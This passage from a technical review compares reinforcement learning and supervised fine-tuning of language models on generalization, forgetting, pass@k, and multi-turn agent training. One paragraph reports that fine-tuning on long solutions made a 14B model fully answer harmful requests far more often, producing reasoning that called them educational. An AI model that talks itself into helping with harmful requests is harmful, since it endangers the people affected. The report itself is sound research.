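These laboratories train their own teachers, mostly with RL, and a specialist can be better than the general model in one area without being larger. It also helps if the teacher and student started as the same model. *MOPD* (2026) compared two teachers for a 30B student, an RL-trained specialist that started as the same 30B model and a 235B model. With the larger teacher, the student scored about 6 and 14 points lower on two benchmarks and at most 1.4 points higher on the other three. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation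 of Large Language Models* likewise concludes that the two models need compatible ways of reasoning, and that the teacher must offer abilities the student hasn't already met in training, not just a higher benchmark score.

A developer trying to improve on the best existing model usually has no stronger model to use as a teacher. Hübotter and colleagues give this as a reason for learning from the environment's feedback instead. Lauffer and colleagues suggest that corrections could also come from human experts, from a model given hints, or from a model given more computing time for each answer. Human experts would be slow, because correcting every turn in DAgger's five rounds of 512 runs, at thirty turns each, would take 76,800 labels.

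## Whether reinforcement learning generalizes better and forgets less

Most of the comparisons so far tested models on tasks much like the ones they trained on. Developers also need to know whether training helps with other tasks and whether it damages abilities the model already had. Many researchers believe RL does better in both respects.

### Changing the rules after training

The title of a 2025 paper by Chu, Zhai and colleagues, *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, became a slogan for the belief that reinforcement learning generalizes better. The paper trained models on two tasks, then tested them under changed rules.

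In the first task, a card game, the model gets four playing cards and must write an equation that uses each value once and equals 24. During training, jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10. In the test they counted as 11, 12 and 13, and the prompt included this rule. If the cards are 2, 3, 9 and a king, 2 + 3 + 9 + 10 works under the training rule. Under the test rule the same sum is 27, so the model needs a different equation, such as (13 − 9) × 2 × 3.

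In the second task, the model follows written directions through city streets. It gave its turns as compass directions such as "north" in training and as relative directions such as "left" in the test.

Chu and colleagues gave an 11B Llama model some SFT on each task, then continued with either RL or more SFT, using equal compute. The card-game rows below give the percentage of games solved under the new rule, and the navigation rows give the percentage of individual steps that were correct.

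| Task under the new rule | Starting model | More SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, cards described in text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Card game, cards shown in a picture | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation, text only | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation, street photographs | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

The damage from SFT is much more striking than the gains from RL, which are only about three points in the card game. The navigation scores are also less impressive than they look, because they count correct steps rather than completed routes. A model that gets 91.8% of steps right would complete about 43% of ten-step routes if its errors were independent. With street photographs, models trained with either method completed no more than 1% of routes under the new rule.

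RL had a clearer advantage when only the images changed. After training on black cards, the RL model solved 41.2% of games with red cards, compared with 23.6% for the starting model and 13.7% after more SFT. On a benchmark of only 18 routes around the world, the RL model trained on New York routes completed 14 (77.8%), compared with 3 (16.7%) for the starting model and 2 (11.1%) after more SFT.

However, only RL gave the model practice at correcting its mistakes. The SFT examples contained only a correct first answer. In RL, the model got feedback from a verifier when it was wrong and could try again, up to five times in the card game. The test also allowed retries and counted a game as solved if any try succeeded. When Chu and colleagues added failed tries to the SFT data for the text version of the card game, SFT still made the model worse under the new rule. But retries did matter for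 RL, which gained 0.5 points on the new rule with one try per game and 6.0 points with ten.

The success of RL also depended on the SFT that came before it. Without SFT, every RL run on the card game failed because the model wrote rambling answers that the verifier couldn't parse. In the navigation task, RL could not fix a model that had been given far too much SFT.

### Instructions that never change

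*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin, Sang and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation for SFT's failure. If every training prompt says that kings count as 10, the model can get every example right without using that sentence. It then ignores the sentence when the rule changes.

They tested this on the card game and on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Their SFT models learned to answer with "up", "down", "left" and "right", and almost always failed when a new prompt asked for the numbers 1 to 4 instead. The researchers then built a version that asked for numbers but accepted only the original words. The models did about as well there as on the training task, so they could still solve the puzzle but weren't following the new instruction.

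The remedy was to vary the prompts. Each Sokoban example used four random words for the moves and defined them, and the card-game examples gave the face cards many different values. SFT models trained this way did much better with unfamiliar instructions and, as they should, much worse in the fake environments.

Training on varied prompts did not prepare the models for harder puzzles. Models trained on a 6×6 Sokoban grid with one box were also tested on 10×10 grids and two boxes, and models trained on a card game were tested on five cards or numbers from 14 to 19. SFT on answers alone did poorly on these harder puzzles. Adding worked reasoning to the examples helped a lot, and SFT with both varied prompts and worked reasoning matched or beat RL.

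But Lin and colleagues got that reasoning from a Qwen3-8B model that they had first trained with RL on each task. Their result shows that SFT can teach a skill that generalizes, but not that anyone could have produced those examples without RL. RL also generalized in Chu and colleagues' experiments even though the training prompts never changed, whereas a developer using SFT has to anticipate which instructions might change and vary them in the training data.

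### Training for longer

The same debate arose over ordinary mathematics training. In 2025, Maggie Huan and colleagues reported that RL on mathematics improved models in other areas, while SFT on mathematics often made them worse at tasks other than reasoning. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, found similar results after one pass through their SFT data, then continued training beyond that pass.

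The table shows how Qwen3-8B's scores changed after training on 20,480 mathematics problems with long, verified solutions from Qwen3-32B.

| Benchmark | Before SFT | After 1 pass | After 8 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 76.8 | 81.9 | 90.1 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 37.5 | 27.3 | 48.5 |
| MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge and reasoning) | 55.2 | 59.0 | 69.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.1 | 24.0 | 31.0 |
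| IFEval (following instructions) | 54.8 | 45.8 | 56.6 |

Stopping after one pass would have made SFT on mathematics look harmful to science, programming and instruction following. The model's science answers averaged 1,200 tokens before training, 25,000 after one pass and 14,000 later in training. Ren and colleagues think the model first copies the length of the solutions and only later learns to use their methods. Excessive training can also do harm. A 14B model trained for 16 passes at a higher, constant learning rate got worse even at mathematics.

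The quality of the solutions also mattered. Fine-tuning the 14B model on short human-written solutions of mixed quality to the same problems lowered its programming score from 37.5% to 20.4%. Fine-tuning it on long solutions to Countdown, an arithmetic game much like Chu and colleagues' card game, raised its science score from 44.1% to 53.0%. Countdown involves no science, so the model probably learned something general about trying an approach, checking it and backtracking. A 1.7B model gained much less from the long mathematics solutions, and its scores on MATH-500 and GPQA Diamond fell.

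Ren and colleagues also ran GRPO on the 14B model with the same questions and the same number of updates. SFT did better on every reasoning benchmark, including science (63.3% against 51.2%) and programming (55.1% against 44.0%). However, SFT learned from a larger model's solutions, and the two methods did not use equal compute.

SFT on long solutions also made the models less safe. The share of harmful requests in a test set that the 14B model answered in a fully harmful way rose from 20.0% to 53.7%. Training on only the final solutions, without the exploratory reasoning, raised it to just 23.3%. After training on the full solutions, the model often produced reasoning that justified answering, for example that the request was educational. The comparison with GRPO did not include this test, so it doesn't show whether RL on mathematics has the same effect.

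### Giving SFT as many attempts

RL usually trains on several attempts at each question, while SFT often trains on only one solution. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* how much of RL's advantage comes from this difference. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 17,000 mathematics questions and tested it on twelve benchmarks in other areas, such as science, planning and everyday physical reasoning. During RL, the model made eight attempts at each question. The SFT examples came from Qwen3-14B, from the finished RL model, or from both.

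| Training | SFT examples | Average on the 12 benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 33.8 |
| RL | – | 43.8 |
| SFT, one correct attempt per question, from Qwen3-14B | 15,607 | 34.9 |
| SFT, one correct attempt per question, from the RL model | 14,512 | 38.7 |
| SFT, one correct attempt per question, 70% from the RL model | about 15,000 | 40.1 |
| SFT, as many attempts as RL, from Qwen3-14B | about 138,000 | 36.7 |
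| SFT, as many attempts as RL, from the RL model | about 138,000 | 43.7 |
| SFT, as many attempts as RL, 90% from the RL model | about 138,000 | 44.4 |

SFT did worse than RL when it used only one correct attempt per question, whichever model wrote the attempts. It matched RL when it used as many attempts as RL did. About 98,600 of those attempts had wrong final answers, and SFT trained on them in the same way as the correct ones. This did no harm overall, probably because most of the steps in the wrong attempts were sound. When SFT used only the 39,600 correct attempts, it did slightly worse than RL.

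Hou and colleagues conclude that SFT can generalize even better than RL, but their evidence for this is weak, and it is safer to conclude that SFT equaled RL. The 90/10 mixture led by 0.6 points, but each score has a standard error of about 0.4, and the researchers trained only one model per method. They also compared several mixtures on the same benchmarks. On Qwen3-8B, the best mixture was 50/50, and it beat RL by 0.1 points.

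SFT did so by copying a model that RL had already trained. That model supplied 90% of the attempts in the best training mixture. When the same number of attempts came from Qwen3-14B alone, SFT finished seven points behind RL. The experiment therefore shows that SFT can pass on what a model learned through RL, but not that a developer could have skipped RL.

Three benchmarks account for about four-fifths of the ten-point gain from RL. The model rose from 9.2% to 45.7% on MMLU-Pro, from 10.9% to 42.9% on a set of hard reasoning puzzles, and from 23.3% to 50.1% on planning. On the other nine, it gained an average of 2.7 points. MMLU-Pro questions have up to ten options, so guessing would score about 10%. Ren and colleagues, using a different test set-up, measured 34.8% for the same untrained model. The untrained model could probably answer many of the questions but didn't state its answers in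 a form the grader could read. Much of what carried over from mathematics may therefore have been the habit of ending with a clear answer.

More attempts per question may also help by showing the model more ways to solve a problem. Another model sorted the solutions into 138 methods, from parity arguments to generating functions. The RL model's solutions covered 101 of these methods with one attempt per question and 132 with eight. When Hou and colleagues removed the rarer methods from the SFT data, the trained model used rare methods in 40 correct MMLU-Pro answers, compared with 108 when the data included them.

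They also found that new attempts helped more than extra passes over a smaller set. But Ren and colleagues found that eight passes over 2,500 examples beat one pass over 20,000. The solutions in their examples were long and hard to learn from, which may be why repetition helped. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026), which studies models that read images as well as text, proposes improving the data in a different way, by filtering the SFT examples. GRPO in effect already skips questions that are too easy or too hard.

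### Forgetting

Ren and colleagues' safety results show that a model can do better on new kinds of task and still lose something it had, so forgetting has to be measured separately. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3B chat model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a 7B robot-control model on picking up a can. They trained dozens of versions with different settings, which let them compare SFT and RL at the same level of success on the new task. They then tested skills unrelated to the training, such as general knowledge and programming for the chat model and opening and closing drawers for the robot.

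The RL models kept their old skills almost intact. The SFT models lost more as they got better at the new task, most of all in mathematics. The RL runs didn't use a KL penalty, so that doesn't explain the difference.

The best predictor of forgetting was how far the model's answers on the new task had moved from those of the original model $\pi_0$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{new task}}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x))\big]$$

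In a small image classifier, a curve based on the KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, whichever method had trained the model. Measures of how far the weights had moved explained only 34% to 58%. In the language models, the KL divergence explained 71% of the variation. A developer can calculate it from the training prompts without listing every skill the model might lose, which makes it a practical warning sign.

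The divisibility question shows why RL tends to move the model less. Suppose again that 15% of the model's attempts reach 400 by subtraction and 10% by counting last digits, while the other 75% are wrong. Many different policies would always be right. The one closest to the original keeps the two methods in the same proportion, so it uses subtraction 60% of the time and last digits 40%. Each method is then four times as likely as before, and the KL divergence from the original model is

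$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=0.6\log\frac{0.60}{0.15}+0.4\log\frac{0.40}{0.10}=\log 4\approx1.39$$

If every demonstration counts last digits, SFT pushes the model towards always using that method, and the divergence is $\log(1/0.10)\approx2.30$. If the demonstrations instead use a method that the model tries once in a thousand attempts, the divergence is about 6.9.

Sampling from a model and keeping only the correct attempts gives the always-correct distribution closest to the original model. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under idealized conditions, a policy gradient with a pass-or-fail reward converges to the closest policy that is always right. Real networks don't meet those conditions, and RL often narrows a model's range of methods more than filtering out incorrect attempts would. The proof also uses the divergence in the opposite direction from the predictor above, although both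 directions predicted forgetting well in the classifier.

If forgetting depends on distance, SFT on the right examples should cause as little forgetting as RL. SFT on an RL-trained model's outputs did match RL's balance of learning and forgetting. In the classifier, where the closest set of correct labels could be calculated, SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than RL.

Song Lai and colleagues had also found in 2025 that RL forgets less, but they attributed this to RL's use of wrong attempts. To separate the two explanations, Shenfeld and colleagues trained the chat model on science questions in four ways. RL that ignored wrong attempts preserved old skills about as well as GRPO. A method that learned from a fixed set of right and wrong answers forgot about as much as SFT. So, at least on this task, the benefit came from training on the model's own attempts.

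Some of the 2026 results described earlier fit this account, while others complicate it. Kaplan and colleagues greatly reduced the forgetting caused by SFT on new facts by penalizing drift in the model's outputs. But in the IBM tool-use study, RL with too high a learning rate badly damaged two models, so training a model on its own attempts doesn't protect it from every kind of harm. Ren and colleagues' 8B model lost 13 points on instruction following early in SFT and later regained them. If forgetting depended only on distance, the model would have had to move back towards its starting point to regain those points. Measuring the KL divergence throughout such a run would be a good test of the theory. So far, the theory rests on fairly small models and doesn't explain how drift on one task damages another.

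### From single answers to agents

Most of this evidence comes from single responses, and the multi-step tasks are much simpler than repairing software. In Chu and colleagues' navigation task, the model moved on only after a correct step, and two wrong answers ended the attempt, so it never had to find its way back from a wrong street. In Sokoban, the player can make mistakes that can't be undone, but the whole board is visible and there are only four moves to choose from.

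The tool-use comparisons are closer to agents' work, but RL's lead over SFT varied between them. On unfamiliar tasks, it was under a point in Laskar and colleagues' study but much larger on customer service in the IBM study, where the researchers had tuned only RL. For forgetting, the robot experiment comes closest to testing an agent, and its results matched those for language models.

The difference between RL and SFT is likely to be larger in long agent tasks, because covariate shift is likely to be worse when the tools are unfamiliar. Demonstrations from a single harness can also have the same weakness as Lin and colleagues' fixed prompts, so using several harnesses, as IQuest does for RL, would be sensible for SFT too.

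An experiment on software repair could settle much of the question. It would start with four copies of one model and train them on the same tasks in different ways:

1. The first copy learns by RL.
2. The second learns by SFT on the finished RL model's runs, with as many runs as RL used.
3. The third learns by SFT on the same number of runs from an unrelated teacher that solves equally many tasks.
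4. The fourth repeatedly attempts the tasks and learns by SFT on its own successful runs.

The researchers would tune each method separately, repeat each run several times, and test throughout training so they don't mistake a temporary dip for the final result. The tests would cover a new harness, a programming language absent from training, older skills, and harmful requests.

If the second copy matched the first, Hou and colleagues' finding would extend to agents, and SFT could pass on what RL had taught. That result wouldn't show that a developer with a good teacher could skip RL, but a match between the third copy and the first would. If the fourth copy did as well as RL and the third did worse, training on the model's own attempts would matter more than penalizing its failures.

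## Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

Because RL reinforces solutions the model has already produced, it may only make the model more reliable at problems it could already solve occasionally. It may also enable the model to solve problems it couldn't solve before. If RL only improves reliability, developers can't use more of it to get a model to solve problems that the pretrained model never could.

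### Counting successes over many attempts

A score based on single attempts can't separate the two possibilities. If a model's score rises from 30% to 60%, it may have learned to solve new problems, or it may now always solve the problems it used to solve half the time. Researchers therefore also measure pass@$k$. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, its chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

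$$\text{pass@}k=1-(1-p)^k$$

With $p=1\%$, pass@1 is 1% but pass@256 is 92%. In practice nobody knows $p$, so researchers make $n$ attempts, count the $c$ correct ones, and calculate the chance that $k$ attempts drawn from the $n$ include a correct one:

$$\text{pass@}k=1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

Suppose two of eight attempts at the divisibility question are right. There are 70 ways to choose four of the eight attempts, and 15 of those choices contain only wrong answers, so pass@4 is 55/70, or 79%.

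Training can move pass@1 and pass@256 in opposite directions. Suppose a test has two questions, and the untrained model solves the first in 20% of attempts and the second in 2%. After RL, it solves the first in 90% of attempts and never solves the second. Pass@1 rises from 11% to 45%, while pass@256 falls from almost 100% to 50%.

Saying that a model can solve a problem only makes sense for a given number of attempts. A language model gives every token a nonzero probability, so with an astronomical number of attempts it would solve any problem, as would random typing. Pass@$k$ therefore can't show what a model could ever do.

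### Base models catch up on single responses

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared how well models solved mathematics, programming and image problems before and after RL. The RL-trained models did better with one or a few attempts at each problem. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the original models caught up and then overtook them. With 128 attempts at each problem on one mathematics benchmark, a 32B model solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems before RL than after.

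They also tracked a 7B model during GRPO training on 2,000 olympiad-level problems. The table shows its scores on 821 other problems from the same collection.

| Training steps | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

The first 150 steps brought most of the gain in pass@1 and barely lowered pass@256. The next 300 steps raised pass@1 by 3.2 points and lowered pass@256 by 4.4 points. But in a comparison of six RL algorithms on these problems, three finished above the model's pass@256 before RL, by at most 0.6 points. The evidence that RL failed to widen the range of problems the model could solve is therefore stronger than the evidence that RL narrowed it.

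The lists of solved problems support the same conclusion. On AIME 2024, the base 7B model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and the RL-trained version solved 19, all of them among the 23. The base model also assigned relatively high probability to the trained model's solutions. Its perplexity on them (the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token) was about as low as on the most typical of its own solutions, although this check covered only two problems.

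Unlike the RL-trained models, a 7B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (fine-tuned on its solutions) solved substantially more problems than its base model at every number of attempts tested. Yue and colleagues attribute the difference to how RL explores. A pretrained model samples mostly from a small part of the space of possible texts, and text far outside that part is usually nonsense that earns no reward. RL therefore reinforces solutions the model already tends to write, whereas a teacher model can supply others.

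The pattern still appears in 2026. In *What Broke & Why*, RL on a 14B model raised pass@1 by 2.1 points and lowered pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary RL lowered pass@256 by an average of 0.5 points across five models.

### Lucky answers and longer training

With many attempts, a model can also reach the right answer by guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues that base models catch up partly because they reach correct answers through flawed reasoning.

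They tested this by counting an attempt only if both its answer and its reasoning were correct. An 8B model checked the reasoning in each attempt several times. By this measure, a 32B model trained with a variant of GRPO stayed ahead of its base model on AIME 2024 and 2025, even at 1,024 attempts. The advantage was less clear on two easier benchmarks, and RL brought no improvement on a third, which includes many physics problems. The judge could explain part of the advantage, since it may be more likely to accept reasoning that the RL-trained model has written out in full.

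Wen and colleagues also show why a reward for answers alone can improve reasoning. Let $\alpha$ be the chance that sound reasoning gives the right answer, $\beta$ the chance that flawed reasoning does, and $p_c$ the share of attempts with sound reasoning. The average reward is $p_c\alpha+(1-p_c)\beta$, so attempts with sound reasoning beat the average by

$$\alpha-\big[p_c\alpha+(1-p_c)\beta\big]=(1-p_c)(\alpha-\beta)$$

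With $\alpha=0.9$, $\beta=0.1$ and $p_c=0.2$, sound attempts score 0.64 above the average and flawed ones 0.16 below it, so GRPO makes sound reasoning more common. But a model that reasons soundly in a fifth of its attempts already has that ability, so the derivation is consistent with either view.

Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection and read some of the solutions. For each model, they checked school-level problems that it solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of its 25 such problems, and the RL-trained model for 23 of its 25. They also found the same crossover in programming, where a lucky guess almost never passes every test. Guessing probably inflates base models' scores on AIME, but it can't explain the whole pattern.

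Another reply is that the RL runs were too short. In 2025, Mingjie Liu and colleagues suggested that earlier experiments had covered only one subject and stopped before real exploration could begin. Wen and colleagues reported that their own prolonged training produced new patterns of reasoning, though they too acknowledged some loss in pass@$k$. Yang Chen and colleagues reported statistically significant gains with up to 1,024 attempts, particularly on recent programming problems. The decline over 450 steps in the table above is evidence against longer training on a small set of mathematics problems, but it doesn't test longer training on varied ones.

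The starting model may matter too. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found that RL applied directly to a pretrained model raised both pass@1 and pass@32, while RL after SFT raised pass@1 and lowered pass@32. But 32 attempts may be too few to show a crossover, since Yue and colleagues sometimes needed hundreds to see one.

A more direct way to extend what a model can solve is to teach it solutions to problems that it fails on every attempt. Cai and colleagues made 256 attempts at each training problem and picked 20 problems that the model rarely or never solved. They fine-tuned the model on a teacher's solutions to these problems, then ran GRPO on a wider set, and did the whole procedure three times. Average pass@256 rose 9.8 points over the base models. Some of this gain came from the teacher, but it supplied far fewer solutions than ordinary distillation would need.

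### Questions that need two searches

An agent receives new information during an attempt, which could let RL teach it combinations of actions that the base model almost never completes. *KARL*, a March 2026 report on an agent that answers questions by searching for information, provided early evidence. After RL, the agent's best score in two attempts was higher than the base model's best in sixteen. This is a large gain in reliability, but RL-trained models usually lead when the number of attempts is this small, so the result doesn't rule out the base model overtaking the agent with more attempts.

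*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) varies both the number of attempts and the number of turns. It uses pass@$(k,T)$, which is pass@$k$ when each attempt can use the environment at most $T$ times. With $T=0$, this is ordinary pass@$k$. More attempts give the model more chances to succeed by luck, while more turns let it build on what it has found.

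Their main test used 100 HotpotQA questions of the form "What is the nationality of the director of Film X?" The agent has to find the director's name before it can search for the nationality. They trained a 7B model with SFT and with RL, using the same 200 questions for both. For SFT, they built one demonstration per question from the dataset's notes on where the evidence was. For RL, they used GRPO with a reward for the correct answer. The table shows the percentage of test questions solved with up to five searches per attempt.

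| Attempts per question | Untrained | SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36.3 | 27.4 | 33.5 |
| 4 | 53.5 | 48.9 | 54.1 |
| 16 | 67.5 | 64.1 | 69.0 |
| 64 | 77.0 | 73.0 | 81.0 |

The RL-trained model did slightly worse than the untrained one with a single attempt but better as the number of attempts grew, which is the reverse of the pattern in mathematics. Zhai and colleagues conclude that RL expanded what the agent could do and that SFT reduced it. On questions that needed two independent searches, the two methods did almost equally well, with 86 solved after RL and 85 after SFT.

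With 64 attempts, RL solved 9 of the dependent-search questions that SFT did not, and SFT solved 1 that RL did not. An exact sign test shows how surprising such a split would be if the methods were equally good. Each question that only one of them solved would then be like a coin toss, and a split of 9 to 1 or more extreme, in either direction, has a probability of

$$2\times\frac{1+10}{2^{10}}\approx0.02$$

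So the difference between RL and SFT is unlikely to be chance. The evidence for a new ability, though, is the comparison with the untrained model, and there RL gained 5 questions and lost 1. The same calculation gives $2\times(1+6)/2^6\approx0.22$, so this split could easily be luck. So could SFT's 3 gains and 7 losses against the untrained model, with a probability of about 0.34. (The overlap on AIME 2024 in Yue and colleagues' study is no firmer by this test. Four problems against none gives 0.125, and their case rests on the same pattern recurring across many models and benchmarks.)

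A model can also fail all 64 attempts at a question it is able to solve. If it succeeds in 1% of attempts, it has a 53% chance of failing all 64. When Zhai and colleagues simulated new sets of attempts from the observed success rates, the RL-trained model solved between 74 and 80 questions in 95% of the simulations, fewer than the 81 it had solved in the real attempts. It must have solved several of those 81 only once or twice.

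More varied attempts might explain the result without any new ability. The RL-trained model tried an average of 45.5 different sequences of searches per question, compared with 40.1 for the untrained model and 14.7 after SFT. The table fits this explanation, since variety helps over 64 attempts but can hurt when there is only one. Sampling the untrained model at a higher temperature, which makes its choices more random, might have had a similar effect, but the researchers tested only one temperature. Fewer questions also needed two searches than intended, since the untrained model solved 67 with at most one search per attempt.

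Their reading of individual attempts is more suggestive. On the five questions that only the RL-trained model solved, the untrained model usually made a sensible first search and found the linking name, but then searched for the wrong thing or picked the wrong name. The trained model began with nearly the same search but made better use of the result.

### Recovering from errors

*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, published in November 2026, gives stronger evidence that RL can expand an agent's abilities. The researchers trained 4- and 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 models on four tasks: writing programs and revising them after seeing test results (DeepCoder-MT), calling tools (BFCL), querying databases (InterCode-SQL), and crossing a grid without falling into holes (FrozenLake). The RL-trained models stayed ahead on all four benchmarks up to 128 attempts.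 The pattern also held with two other RL algorithms and on a benchmark of realistic terminal tasks.

Much of this advantage disappeared when the agents had fewer turns. The next table gives pass@8 for the 4B model. The prompt included the number of turns left. "Mixed" is RL with a turn limit that varied during training.

| Task and full limit | Quarter of the turns: untrained | RL | Mixed | All turns: untrained | RL | Mixed |
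|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake, 70 turns | 30.3 | 28.7 | 37.6 | 61.6 | 72.4 | 73.5 |
| DeepCoder-MT, 10 turns | 34.0 | 29.2 | 38.1 | 48.3 | 59.0 | 61.2 |
| BFCL, 24 turns | 3.0 | 2.5 | 8.5 | 26.4 | 30.2 | 30.8 |
| InterCode-SQL, 10 turns | 23.1 | 23.1 | 28.9 | 33.5 | 46.0 | 47.5 |

With a quarter of the turns, ordinary RL was no better than no training on any of the four tasks. The 8B model did worse after RL on all of them, falling from 42.8% to 31.5% on DeepCoder-MT. Even with the short limit, a good enough model could still finish the programming and database tasks, because each turn is a complete submission and one could be enough.

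The researchers then compared single actions. They collected situations from the runs of both the untrained and the RL-trained 4B model, and had each model propose 16 next actions for each. In FrozenLake, they calculated the exact value of each move, assuming perfect play afterwards. In DeepCoder-MT, they scored each program by the share of tests it passed. The RL-trained model's actions had a higher average score than the untrained model's in only 42.8% of FrozenLake situations and 46.8% of DeepCoder-MT situations.

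The result reversed after an error. The researchers injected errors in FrozenLake by making a random move that led away from the goal, and in DeepCoder-MT by having a small model damage the program so that it failed more tests. The RL-trained model then chose the better next action in 65.7% of FrozenLake situations and 67.3% of DeepCoder-MT situations. When it continued from the same points, it succeeded 51.3% of the time in FrozenLake, compared with 38.6% for the untrained model, and 38.5% of the time in DeepCoder-MT, compared with 22.9%. On BFCL, where the errors came from the models' own runs, the RL-trained model corrected a failed tool call in its next action 41.4% of the time, compared with 27.2% for the untrained model.

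This helps explain why the gains depend on the number of turns. An agent that submits a rough program, reads the failed tests and then fixes the program can do well with ten turns but badly with two. A lower score for one action also doesn't necessarily mean that the model has lost an ability, because a rough first program may be a reasonable way to find out what the tests check. In FrozenLake, a detour around the holes looks wasteful if the model makes no mistakes in the rest of the run, but it may suit a model that still makes them.

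One remedy is to score every action. This worked in FrozenLake, where the researchers knew the exact value of each move, but they had no such values for tool calling. There, two algorithms that estimate the value of each step did about as well as GRPO, and even a strong language model couldn't judge actions reliably across tasks.

An alternative, BudgetMix, keeps the reward the same and varies the turn limit. For each training task, it picks a limit at random from 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of the full number of turns. An attempt that runs out of turns gets no reward, so the model has to finish quickly when the limit is low but can still practise long repairs when it is high. With a quarter of the turns, BudgetMix raised success by an average of 7.5 points over ordinary RL across the models, tasks and algorithms. With all the turns, it did slightly better on average. It also kept the quality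 of single actions from falling during training. The weakness with few turns therefore came mostly from always training with a generous limit, and a developer who expects tight limits in use can fix it with this small change to training.

### Likely steps and unlikely runs

The study also measured how probable the trained model's actions were under the untrained model. In the terminal tasks, their average negative log-probability was 12.20, compared with 10.25 for the untrained model's own actions, which makes a typical action from the trained model about a seventh as likely. The two distributions overlapped a lot, so the trained model was mostly doing things that the untrained model might also have done.

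Over complete runs the difference was enormous. For each successful run, the researchers added up the log of the ratio between the two models' probabilities:

$$\text{LLR}=\sum_t\big[\log\pi_{\text{RL}}(r_t\mid h_t)-\log\pi_{\text{base}}(r_t\mid h_t)\big]$$

Here $r_t$ is everything the model wrote at turn $t$, including its reasoning, and $h_t$ is the history before it. The total was about 228 for the RL-trained model's successful runs, so such a run was roughly $10^{99}$ times as likely under the trained model as under the untrained one. The total for the untrained model's successful runs was 26. The gap was still large among runs of similar length.

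The first number is weaker evidence than it looks. On average, any model gives its own runs a higher probability than another model does, so even a harmless change in writing style would add up to a large total over thousands of tokens. The totals also include reasoning, while the comparison of single actions doesn't. Many different runs can complete the same task, so the rarity of one run doesn't show that success was rare. Measuring how rare success was requires counting successes, as pass@$k$ does.

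Still, the idea behind the analysis explains how RL can expand an agent's range without teaching it any new kind of step. Suppose a difficult repair involves eight errors, and the agent must recover from each to finish. The untrained model recovers 30% of the time and the RL-trained model 60%. If the recoveries are independent, their chances of completing the repair are

$$0.3^8\approx0.00007\qquad\text{and}\qquad0.6^8\approx0.017$$

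With 128 attempts, the untrained model has a 0.8% chance of at least one success and the trained model has an 89% chance. The untrained model could already recover from each of these errors, and with 100,000 attempts it would almost certainly complete the repair too. But from 128 attempts alone, a researcher would conclude that RL had taught the agent to do something the base model couldn't. If the turn limit left no time for recovery, the trained model would have no advantage.

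RL wouldn't depend on the untrained model succeeding at this particular repair, which would take about 15,000 attempts on average. The model could practise on easier repairs with one or two errors, where it succeeds often enough for RL to reinforce, and the better habits would then help with the harder one.

Yue and colleagues' results fit the same account. Before RL, their 7B model could already solve 69% of the olympiad problems within 256 attempts, which left RL little room to add new ones. On this view, the effect of RL depends on how rare success was before training, and the number of turns matters because success usually gets rarer as more things have to go right. RL could therefore expand what a model can solve in a single response, as it does in agent tasks, if the response needs a long chain of difficult deductions.

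### Telling a new ability from a rare one

A useful test would first measure how often the model succeeded before reinforcement learning. If a model fails all of 64 attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 4.6%, at the usual 95% confidence level. If it fails all of 2,048 attempts, the limit is about 0.15%. Researchers should also use one set of attempts to find problems that seem newly solvable and another to confirm them, because some will seem so only by luck. The models before and after training should have the same turn limits, and each should use the temperature at which it performs best.

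Szot, Kirchhof and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration*, come closest to meeting the first requirement. Their untrained coding agent solved 69% of the training problems at least once in 2,048 attempts. Their best ordinary RL method ended with a 64% success rate on single attempts. They then had the agent write a short strategy before each action, sampled the strategies at a higher temperature to make them more varied, and sometimes showed the agent a failed strategy to improve on. With these changes, RL reached 73% on single attempts.

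RL used no stronger model, so it had evidently found solutions that 2,048 ordinary attempts had missed. But the agent had trained on these problems, and it could have learned solutions to particular problems instead of a general skill. Szot and colleagues do also report better results on unseen tasks. A further control would give the untrained model the same strategy prompts and feedback, and as many attempts as RL made in training.

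A model with a very low success rate may be missing a step, or it may just be failing to combine steps it already knows. To find out which, researchers could take a successful run from the trained model and let the untrained model continue from each turn. Suppose the untrained model almost never completes the DeepChem repair from the beginning. If it often chooses a suitable next action wherever it starts, RL has made a rare combination common. If it fails in thousands of attempts from one particular turn, but succeeds easily once given the next action, that action is the best candidate for something RL added.

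## How much one reward per attempt can teach

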